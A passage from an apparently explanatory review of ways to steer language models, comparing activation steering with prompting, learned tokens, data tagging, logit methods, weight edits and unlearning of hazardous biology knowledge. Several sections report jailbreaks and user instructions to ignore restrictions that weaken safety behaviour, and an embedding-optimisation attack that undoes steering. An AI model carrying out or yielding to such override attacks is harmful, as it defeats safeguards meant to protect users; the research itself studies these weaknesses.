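AxBench checks whether an answer is fluent and on topic, but not whether it is correct. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested correctness using Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds SAE features that separate them, and chooses a value for each feature. The researchers asked two Llama models 171 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, while trying to give the answers one of 14 qualities, such as being humorous or concise.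 GPT-4o-mini scored the behaviour and coherence of each answer.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unchanged | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
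| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but the models got far more questions wrong. The losses were largest for qualities that exam answers don't normally have. The 8B model answered 24.7% of questions correctly when steered to be "educational", about the rate expected from guessing, and 60.8% when steered to be concise. An answer also counted as wrong if the model didn't mark its final choice in the required format, so some of the loss reflects broken writing rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the steering values the tool chose, and weaker steering might have done less harm.

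Other tests found little loss of general ability. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five methods, including the difference of averages, a probe and ReFT-r1, and chose the steering strength by balancing compliance with harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics changed significantly in only one case, when a vector trained directly on example answers cut the MMLU score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 62% to 33%. Each test had 500 questions, so smaller losses could have gone unnoticed.

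On plain harmful requests, the steered models stayed about as safe as before, partly because the training examples included refusals of such requests. But when the researchers put a jailbreak (text designed to trick a model into complying) in front of the request, every method lowered every model's safety score, by between 0.05 and 0.30. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of averages raised compliance with the harmless questions from 84% to 92% but cut the safety score under jailbreaks from 0.55 to 0.27.

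Goyal and Daumé give a plausible explanation. In one of the models, they found that a jailbreak moves the activation of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken request. They did not test a prompt that asks the model to refuse less, so their result shows a drawback of steering, but we don't know whether prompting would avoid it.

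Yang and colleagues included prompts in their evaluation suite, SteerScope. They tested 23 methods in the two Gemma-2 models and measured 11 side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. The results below are for three of their measures in Gemma-2-9B, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The "short prompt" is one fixed sentence that tells the model to mention the concept even if doing so makes no sense.

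| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

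Across all 11 side effects, A-PSR made the model worse by an average of 12% of each measure's range. No method that changes activations expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without also doing more damage. This held for nearly all the side-effect weightings the researchers tried, and in about 90% of cases when a few measures received almost all the weight.

Methods that use a simple average or an SAE feature did worst, making answers much less relevant while expressing the concept only slightly more strongly. Training the intervention helps, probably because the training directly penalises bad answers. Prompting has the same trade-off when the instruction is crude, as with the short prompt. In this model, the short prompt expressed the concept slightly more strongly than A-PSR did. In the 2B model, A-PSR expressed it much more strongly than either prompt, so steering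 may be more useful when a model follows instructions poorly.

Switching from English to other languages also weakened steering more in the smaller model. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of averages kept only 46% of its overall gain when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while the written prompt kept all of it. In the 9B model, the difference of averages kept 88% and the prompt kept 95%.

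### What the comparisons leave out

Most of these results come from two Gemma models released in 2024. The largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, is also well behind current models, and its test covered only one steering tool. Prompting improved with model size in both sets of Gemma results, so simple vectors seem unlikely to catch up with it in stronger models on the same kind of task. But a trend across models of 2 to 27 billion parameters is a weak basis for predicting results in much larger ones.

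AxBench's task also suits prompting unusually well, because every concept comes with a written description and developers train chat models to follow written instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very narrow, because they come from SAE features, and that the test instructions aren't particularly related to them. Developers rarely need this kind of control, such as making a model mention apple trees while answering a question about tax.

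Steering compares better with prompting on some other tasks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a new steering method in three models. Prompting was still the best on AxBench, but the new method did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality traits and emotion in all three models. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but prompting may work less well for truthfulness because an instruction to be truthful contains no information about which of the model's beliefs are false.

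Prompts are also weaker when a user tries to override them. The RePS researchers tried to stop models from doing certain things while users told the models to ignore the restriction. Scored out of 2 for keeping to the restriction while still giving a good answer, Gemma-3-27B got 0.275 with the better of two prompt placements and 0.734 with a RePS vector. Prompts did worse in the larger models, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. When users didn't attack the restriction, prompting suppressed concepts better in every model.

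This result seems to conflict with Goyal and Daumé's finding that steering makes jailbreaks more effective, but one vector held the model back from something the user wanted, while the other made it more willing to comply. A developer should therefore test a vector before using it, both on ordinary requests and on requests from users who want the opposite of the behavior it promotes.

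## Can a feature be controlled through the input or the output alone?

A written instruction needs only black-box access, and it works better than most steering vectors when the feature is easy to describe. For features that are hard to describe, or that instructions fail to control, researchers have tried learned words, tags in the training data and changes to the next-token probabilities. Some of these methods need white-box access to prepare but not to use, so the two stages have to be judged separately.

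### Adding a new word

Neologism learning adds one word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. To make "~short", a word for short answers, they started from the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate". They then added "Give me a ~short answer" to hundreds of questions and adjusted the new word's embedding by gradient descent until short answers became more likely.

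Each training question x comes with an answer that has the concept, y⁺, and an ordinary answer, y⁻. Let r(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer:

r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

Here p₀ is the probability before training. The loss is

L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(βr(y⁺)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The part of the loss with both answers decreases as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. It could also decrease if both answers became less likely but the probability of y⁻ dropped faster, so the other part rewards raising the probability of y⁺ itself. The constant β controls how sharply the loss responds.

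Hewitt and colleagues measured how much each learned word closed the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, the words closed 92% of the gap on average. The weakest word, for long answers, closed 36%. On five of the concepts, the learned words closed about 100% of the gap, compared with 46% for ten examples in the prompt. The same ten examples closed 86% in Gemini-2.5-Pro, so a learned word may be less useful with a stronger model.

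They also made words for five random AxBench concepts. The table gives the overall score, from 0 to 2, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge.

| Concept | No instruction | Written prompt | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and places | 0.40 | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Forms of "write" | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| Payments and salaries | 0.12 | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| Streams and streaming | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Images and their data types | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

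The new words did about as well as the written prompts. They could hardly have done much better, because they were trained on the model's own answers to those prompts. The results show that one embedding can hold the same information as a descriptive sentence, but not that it has any advantage for concepts people can already describe.

The evidence that a trained word has an advantage over prompting is better when the concept is hard to describe in an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to stand for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt.

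### Combining new words

A user can put several learned words into one sentence, or write "not" in front of one. When each word was trained separately in a single sentence pattern, prompts combining two concepts closed 52% of the gap on average. Training about ten times as long on 16 patterns, some negated, raised this to 76%.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained three new words together, one each for short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigns high probability. When they asked for all three properties at once, the new words scored 0.48 and examples in the prompt scored 0.39, on a scale where 1 means that every answer has every property. The whole advantage came from the Gemini property. The new words produced answers with many numbers only 47% of the time, compared with 87% for the examples. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*,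 from January 2026, adds a learned token for "and", whose embedding isn't close to that of any ordinary word, including "and".

### New words and LoRA

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with LoRA in Mistral 7B Instruct. A new word required training 4,096 numbers, while LoRA required training about 3.4 million. Both methods used the same 1,030 questions and training settings. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed.

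| Method | Answers under 50 words | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words at once | 84.5% | 23.4% |

LoRA's negative score is misleading because the LoRA model repeated itself on some questions until it reached the length limit, which raised its average length above that of the untrained model. Its median answer closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues didn't look for good LoRA settings, so a properly tuned LoRA model might well have matched or beaten the new words. But the new words have a practical advantage, because the model behaves normally whenever the user leaves them out. The last row shows that two words trained separately may not work well together.

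### Turning the word into ordinary text

The embedding table is part of the model's weights, so only someone who can change the weights can add a word to it. Anyone can then type the word into a prompt, and the forward pass runs as usual. A customer of a closed model would need the provider to add the word.

Hewitt and colleagues found a partial way around this. They asked the model what each new word meant, had another model condense the answers into an instruction, and used that instruction in place of the word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves. Some of the model's explanations made little sense to people. For example, when asked for synonyms of a word trained to give one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced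 the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the researchers had never trained on the word, from 37 sentences to 4.

One can also start from a steering vector and search for text with the same effect. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) does this because activation steering needs white-box access at every generation step. The method adds a steering vector to a model's activations, then searches for a suffix, a string of tokens at the end of the prompt, that produces similar activations without the vector. For a vector that made a model answer in German, the suffix reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and worked well on other prompts and other models.

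This is consistent with the proof that almost no steered activation can be produced exactly by a prompt, because an approximate match was enough to get German output. But anyone can ask for German in three words, so the result is weak evidence about features that are hard to ask for.

### Steering only the start of an answer

Prefix steering does change activations, but only at the start of generation. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) add a steering vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at a few tokens after it, then let the model continue without intervening again. They wanted steering to work more like a prompt, which also acts at the beginning and affects everything after it through attention.

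Their proof for a single attention head shows why one changed token can replace an added one. The head's output is a weighted average of what it reads from earlier tokens. Suppose the last prompt token has weight a and value v, and an extra instruction token would have weight b and value u. If the other tokens have total weight Z and a weighted sum of values S, the output with the extra token is

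(S + av + bu) / (Z + a + b).

Steering the last token instead changes its weight to a′ and its value to v′, which gives

(S + a′v′) / (Z + a′).

The outputs are equal if a′ = a + b and v′ = (av + bu) / (a + b). For example, if the existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and the extra token would have weight 3 and value 10, the steered token needs weight 4 and value 8. Zhu and Zhu prove that a single steering vector can make both changes if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value.

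The match holds for one attention head in one layer, with the rest of the text's activations held fixed. The error can grow as later tokens attend to the context differently. The proof therefore makes it plausible that a brief push could act like a prompt, but only experiments can show whether it does in a whole model.

Zhu and Zhu steered four open models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using ordinary differences of averages. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less harm to accuracy on other tasks. In one case, steering a single token towards refusal made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry", and it kept refusing without further steering. Steering briefly at the start also changed how models formatted the final answer to a mathematics problem, even after the reasoning in between.

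Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering controlled the models better than prompting for refusing harmful requests and giving the final answer in plain text. Models tend to box mathematical answers even without being asked, and Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting was weaker for plain text because the instruction goes against this tendency.

### When the model can't see what the prompt asks for

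A prompt can also fail because the model barely represents the feature. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) studies this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model usually has a vision encoder, which converts patches of the image into activations, and a language model, which processes those activations along with the question.

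The researchers made images that combined different objects, either by putting one in the foreground and another in the background or by merging the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another. They asked the model which of 16 objects the image showed, and tried to make it choose the one in a particular position or at a particular level of detail. An automatic search found the best wording for each prompt. They also trained probes to identify the objects from the model's activations at every layer.

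The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B chose the intended object, as a share of the answers that named an object in the image. The probe column gives the best accuracy in any layer of the models tested, averaged over the objects in that type of image.

| Intended object | Probe | Neutral prompt | Best prompt | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 96–99% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Background | 86% | 47.1% | 63.2% | 97.3% |
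| Coarse shapes | 72% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 99.3% |
| Fine detail | 72% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% |
| Green channel | 49% | 47.1% | 48.8% | 86.2% |
| Red channel | 49% | 32.6% | 33.0% | 44.7% |
| Blue channel | 49% | 20.3% | 29.0% | 29.7% |

Prompts worked almost perfectly where probes could easily decode the objects, and had much less effect elsewhere. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked no better. For foreground and background, colour and fine detail, the models could almost never identify what the examples had in common.

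The steering tokens in the last column are 32 learned lists of numbers that the researchers added to the image patches inside the vision encoder. The encoder processes them together with the patches, so they change how it represents the image, and what comes out also acts as extra input to the language model. If pₜ is the probability of the intended object and P is the total probability of all the objects in the image, training minimises

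−log pₜ − λ log P.

The second term, weighted by λ, stops the tokens from making the model name objects that aren't there. When λ was low, the tokens for colour in InternVL3.5-8B reached 90–93%, but 12–28% of the model's answers named an absent object.

Poor readability therefore predicts where prompting will stop making progress, but it doesn't limit steering, since the tokens raised the green channel to 86%. They had little effect on blue, and a test on another image property, the strength of each frequency, failed completely. The tokens also need more access than a prompt, because someone has to insert them into the encoder whenever the model processes an image, though without overwriting any activations.

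### Tagging the training data

If a model has seen the feature's value next to every text during training, a user can later control the feature by supplying a value. This idea is older than most work on steering vectors. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2017 that generated text according to stated attributes. CTRL, a language model from 2019, did this on a larger scale by training on texts labelled with their source, such as a web address or a section of Reddit. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues marked segments of pretraining text as good or bad according to human preferences. The resulting model produced less undesirable text and did about as well on other tasks.

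A tag works because it replaces a guess. Without one, the model has to infer the source f from the context c, and its prediction for the next word x is an average over the possible sources:

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) p(f | c)

Suppose "lol" has a 5% chance of coming next in Reddit text and no chance in an encyclopedia. If the context suggests a 20% chance that the text is from Reddit, the model gives "lol" a probability of 1%. If the text has a Reddit tag, the probability is 5%, whatever the rest of the context suggests about the source.

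Later work has used tags both to instruct the model and to detect unsafe output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) adds source information to the training data, and users then steer the model by putting a web address before the prompt. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token throughout unsafe training texts. When the model writes, the software avoids continuations in which that token becomes likely.

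These schemes can only control features that someone thought to tag. To cover more features, Castillo and colleagues used an SAE from an existing model, Gemma 3 4B, to label each short segment of their training text. They removed poor features, grouped similar ones, and ended with 844 groups covering 7,208 SAE features. The new model, Mancelle-3B, receives the active and inactive groups through a separate input that the text can't alter. When it writes, it predicts the next segment's features, and the user mixes the desired features into that prediction.

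On AxBench concepts, Mancelle-3B expressed the concept about as strongly as prompted versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, though its answers were worse overall. Its main advantage appeared when another model added text to the request to try to undo the steering. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 26% for prompted Qwen and 19% for prompted SmolLM3.

Training on examples of steering accounts for part of that difference. Pythia-2.8B, an older model, kept 85% after being fine-tuned on Mancelle's steered conversations with the instruction in the prompt. But against a stronger attack, which optimised the numbers in four added embeddings, the fine-tuned Pythia models kept only 33–42%, while Mancelle-3B kept 81%. A separate input therefore seems to give protection that ordinary prompts don't, at least against attacks through the text. Attackers who could change Mancelle's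 activations weakened its steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

Labelling takes a lot of compute. It used only 5–10% of the computing budget because the researchers repeated a small set of data nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to train without repeats would take about half as much compute as the training itself. Even the small set contained hundreds of millions of segments, and each needed its own feature values. Tagging therefore requires instance-level knowledge when developers train the model instead of when it answers. An SAE can supply that knowledge without human labellers, but any mistakes in its readings become part of the training data.

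### Training a model to use or ignore a feature

In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) wanted users to be able to steer models with ordinary language. They objected that steering vectors need white-box access at inference and a new intervention for every behaviour. They instead fine-tuned a model on instructions to focus on one feature or ignore another, where the correct answer depends on the instruction.

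Suppose a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the training data links government documents with the answer "contradiction". When a pair of sentences from government documents agree, the training answer is "contradiction" if the instruction is to focus on the document type, and the correct answer if the instruction is to ignore it. Working out these answers requires knowing the document type of every training example. After training, the user only writes the instruction, and the model has to recognise the document type itself.

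The researchers trained three open models this way. On document types absent from training, the models still followed instructions to ignore the type, or to focus on the real task, more than 80% of the time. In tests of social bias, they also followed instructions about three features left out of training, such as a particular kind of group membership. Most of the tests had a fixed set of answers, so the evidence is weaker for style or tone in free writing.

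### Changing the output probabilities

The last place to intervene is after the model has scored every possible next word. DExperts, a method from 2021, uses two smaller models for this. The expert has learned from text with the desired feature and the anti-expert from text without it. With a strength α, the new scores are

s′ = s_base + α(s_expert − s_anti).

Words that the expert prefers more than the anti-expert does become more likely. Suppose a model is about to greet someone, the expert has learned from formal letters and the anti-expert from casual messages. With α at 1 and only three possible words, the calculation is as follows:

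| Word | Base score | Expert | Anti-expert | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 21.2% | 86.7% |
| Hey | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 57.6% | 11.7% |
| Yo | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 21.2% | 1.6% |

Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. The small models process the same text and compute new scores at every word, so nobody has to measure how formal the conversation already is.

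Proxy-tuning uses the same formula to imitate fine-tuning. The expert is a small model after fine-tuning, and the anti-expert is the same model before it. The difference in their scores estimates the change that fine-tuning would have made to the large model's scores. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applied this to Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from a different family. The combination consistently outperformed both the large model and the small tuned model. Models from different families normally divide text into different tokens, so their scores can't be compared token by token, but this method compares them byte by byte.

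*CoGate* (2026) points out that the formula uses only the difference between the two models, regardless of how confident the expert is. A word to which the expert gives 80% and the anti-expert 40% gets the same boost as one to which they give 0.002% and 0.001%, even though the expert's probability in the second case gives little reason to boost the word.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to avoid both internal access and extra models. The method counts how often each token occurs in labelled texts, such as polite and impolite messages, and gives a token a high score if it is reliably more common in the desired kind. As the model writes, the software picks the highest-scoring of its most likely next tokens and adds a fixed bonus δ to their logits. A bonus of 1.5, the best value in one test, multiplies a token's odds relative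 to tokens without the bonus by about 4.5.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the generated text had the intended reading level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for prompting and 35.1% for DExperts. For politeness, the figures were 77.2%, 56.7% and 68.8%. The comparison is unfair to prompting because this was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. A table of word counts also suits reading level and politeness, which depend heavily on vocabulary. It would probably do little to control a feature such as sarcasm, because a sarcastic sentence may use the same words as a sincere one.

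One can even do without labelled texts by running the same model twice, with and without a written instruction. *DIAL* (2026) gives the formula, which in terms of scores is

s′ = s_without + α(s_with − s_without).

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting. At 0.5 the instruction has half its usual effect on the scores, and at 2 it has twice the effect. Beyond 2 the text tends to become less coherent. The strength of a prompt can therefore be adjusted like that of a steering vector, but every token needs two forward passes. *DIAL* avoids the second pass by training an adapter to imitate the result. The adapter edits activations, so this faster version needs white-box access again.

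### What each method requires

The table separates preparation from use. "Scores" means the model's next-token scores or probabilities, together with control over which token comes next.

| Method | To prepare it | To use it | Feature value for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word | Weights, and answers with and without the concept | The word in a prompt, once someone has added it to the model | Not needed |
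| Description of a new word | The same, then questions to the model | Text only | Not needed |
| Suffix that imitates a vector | Activations and a steering vector | Text only | Not needed |
| Prefix steering | Activations and contrasting examples | Activations, briefly for each answer | Not needed |
| Steering tokens for images | Weights, and images with known contents | Access inside the vision encoder | Needed in training only |
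| Tagged training data | Control of training | A tag in the prompt or a separate input | Needed for every training text; user supplies the desired value |
| Focus instructions | Weights | Text only | Needed for every training example |
| Expert and anti-expert | Two small models and suitable texts | Scores | Small models respond to it |
| Word counts | Labelled texts | Scores | Not needed |
| With and without an instruction | Nothing | Scores from two passes | Not needed |

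Many features can therefore be controlled without white-box access while the model answers, but most of the alternatives require someone to have had that access earlier or to have trained the model. A customer of a closed model can do neither, but can prepare a description or a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one. The word "lack" and the German suffix both worked on other models too, but two successes with brevity and language are weak evidence for subtler features, so each new text needs testing on the model where it will be used.

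## Can the feature be dealt with in training or written into the weights?

Someone who can change a model's weights can make steering permanent, so nobody has to intervene while the model answers. A developer can also intervene earlier, by training the model in a way that keeps an unwanted feature out of its normal behaviour. Both approaches require access to the model before people use it, but not afterwards.

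### A fixed vector as a bias

An MLP's last step multiplies the activations of its neurons, x, by a table of weights W and adds the result to the residual stream. Many networks also add a list of constants b, called a bias:

output = Wx + b

Steering by adding αv after this layer makes the output Wx + (b + αv). Changing the bias from b to b + αv produces the same output and lets the model run on ordinary software, but the match is exact only if the steering covers every token. Many steering methods start only at the end of the prompt, whereas a bias applies to every token.

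*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained one steering vector per layer for four Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems. In these eight tests, models with the vectors often matched the accuracy of models fully tuned with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

Some recent models have no bias terms, but training can create the equivalent of one. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model without bias terms that often repeats itself while reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers. Of the 1,398 weights in one edit, 64% belonged to four channels in the first three layers whose activations barely vary. One channel's activation averages −2.688, with a standard deviation of 0.067. Changing that channel's output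 weights by Δ therefore adds about −2.688Δ to the layer's output at every token, which is almost a fixed vector, as a bias term would be.

To test this, Syed trained the output weights of just those four channels, calculated the vector that each layer now added, and steered the original model with the three vectors. On 96 mathematics problems, the original model got 11.5% right, the edited model 42.7% and the steered model 45.8%. The edited and steered models were only three problems apart, although the steered model finished its reasoning 57 times and the edited model 69 times.

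### Clamping as a change to the weights

Clamping an SAE feature to α adds (α − z)d, where z is the feature's present value and d its decoder direction. With a ReLU encoder, an active feature has the value z = w·h + b, where b is now the encoder's constant for that feature. Clamping then gives

h′ = h + (α − w·h − b)d = (I − dwᵀ)h + (α − b)d.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and dwᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢwⱼ. The dwᵀ term is called a rank-one change because it can alter h only along one direction, d. The remaining term, (α − b)d, is a bias.

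Suppose d = (1, 0), w = (1, 0.5), b = −1 and the target is 10. The activation (2, 4) has a feature value of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so clamping adds 7 to the first number and gives (9, 4). The matrix formula gives (−2, 4) + (11, 0), which is also (9, 4).

The matrix formula fails when the feature is inactive, because a plain weight change can't reproduce ReLU's switch between active and inactive. For the activation (−6, 2), w·h + b is −6, which ReLU turns into 0. Clamping should add 10 and give (4, 2), but the formula adds 16 and gives (10, 2). SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so this error would be common.

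One extra neuron could build clamping into the weights. Clamping adds αd − ReLU(w·h + b)d, which is a fixed vector plus the output of a neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weights −d. But adding a neuron changes the model's architecture, so software written for the original model might not run the modified one.

Editing a layer's existing weights also leaves part of the residual stream unchanged. Replacing W with (I − dwᵀ)W changes what that layer writes, but not what earlier layers wrote.

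### The Astra edit

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) describes a widely read experiment that used a rank-one change of this kind. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The change helped mainly by making the model get stuck less often.

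Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the algebra. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of sound reasoning and a repetitive version of it. It took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text and scaled it to length 1, which gave a "loop direction" u. Each column wⱼ of W is the vector that neuron j adds to the residual stream when it is active. For 64 neurons in each of two layers, Astra replaced this vector with

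wⱼ′ = wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u.

Subtracting the component along u once would have removed it. Subtracting it six times reverses and enlarges it, so a neuron that used to add 2 units along u now adds −10. Over the whole layer, the edit adds

(v·x)u, where vⱼ = −6(u·wⱼ) for the edited neurons and 0 for the rest.

The edit steers along a fixed direction, with a strength v·x that depends linearly on the neurons' activations. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, disputing the original description of the edit as a new way of programming networks. They argue that Astra behaved like a clever researcher applying known steering techniques.

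The edit acts partly like a gate because it pushes harder when the model is looping. Astra had chosen the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most along u in looping text, and Syed found that they wrote 40–56% more along u when the model was looping than when it finished its answer. A weight change can't add a new gate, but it can use the neurons' existing responses. The edit has no threshold, however, so it also pushes sound reasoning.

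Astra found the strength by trial and error. On practice problems, accuracy rose from about 9% to 33% when it removed u from everything the two layers wrote, and to 48% when it subtracted u three times. The same kind of edit with a random direction reached only 12.5%. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for v by solving a standard optimisation problem to find the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u and barely affects productive ones. Barry's edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

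The choice of example texts also mattered. When Barry took the direction from the model's own looping and productive reasoning, the score was 47.8%. Zhi Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a better direction than real ones. They improved the edit further by training a separate vector to set how strongly to push.

An edit that pushes almost equally at every token behaves differently. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored higher, at 52.1% to 45.7%. Syed's edit makes the model stop early, while Astra's lets it think for longer. Combining Astra's edit with a larger one of Syed's at half strength raised the score to 62.2%. The two edits don't give a clean comparison between fixed and variable steering, because 36% of the weights in Syed's 1,398-weight edit lie outside the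 four nearly constant channels, and those weights alone raised accuracy more than the other 64% did. The original model also scored 41.0% with its thinking mode off, so much of the gain comes from letting the model finish.

A developer can also look for a direction among the weights themselves. In *Steering language models with weight arithmetic*, researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If Θ₊ and Θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the steered model has the weights

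Θ′ = Θ + k(Θ₊ − Θ₋).

This applies the difference-of-averages idea to weights, with k as the steering strength. It worked on sycophancy and other traits, and often generalised further than activation steering.

### Training a model to suppress chosen features

A developer can train a model to suppress a feature in some contexts and keep it in others. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used this method to remove dangerous knowledge from two open models. Suppressing SAE features at run time leaves that knowledge in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the suppression.

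The method needs two sets of texts. For biology, the target set contained abstracts on expert-level virology and the other set contained general biology. Ashuach and colleagues first kept the SAE features that were active on many more tokens in the target set. They then dropped those with a low ratio

ρ = A_target / (A_general + ε),

where A is the sum of a feature's values over all tokens in a set, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

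They then trained a LoRA adapter to lower the values of the chosen features on the target texts while keeping the activations on the general texts close to the original model's and preserving the final layer's activations on a few harmless sentences about related subjects. For the general texts, the penalty was the average of ‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ is the original model's activation. After training, the model runs without the SAE.

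The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. RMU and ELM, two earlier methods for removing knowledge, change whole activations instead of selected features. Another model scored fluency on texts about biology, using a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
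| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to near the 25% expected from guessing, with a loss of less than three percentage points on ordinary biology. But fluency fell by more than a third. In Gemma-2-2B, RMU removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than CRISP (27.8% accuracy against 29.7%), but it reduced accuracy on ordinary biology from 55.3% to 48.8%, while CRISP reduced it only to 54.5%.

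The results were weaker for computer security, where the models knew less to begin with. Gemma's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.9% to 27.3%. On a combined score that also counts fluency and the knowledge worth keeping, CRISP did better than the other two methods but worse than no intervention, at 49.0 against 52.6. These scores don't measure how easily someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model again, which matters for any model that people can download.

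### Asking for the unwanted trait

Training data sometimes shows a useful trait and an unwanted one together. In inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removes the instruction when people use the model.

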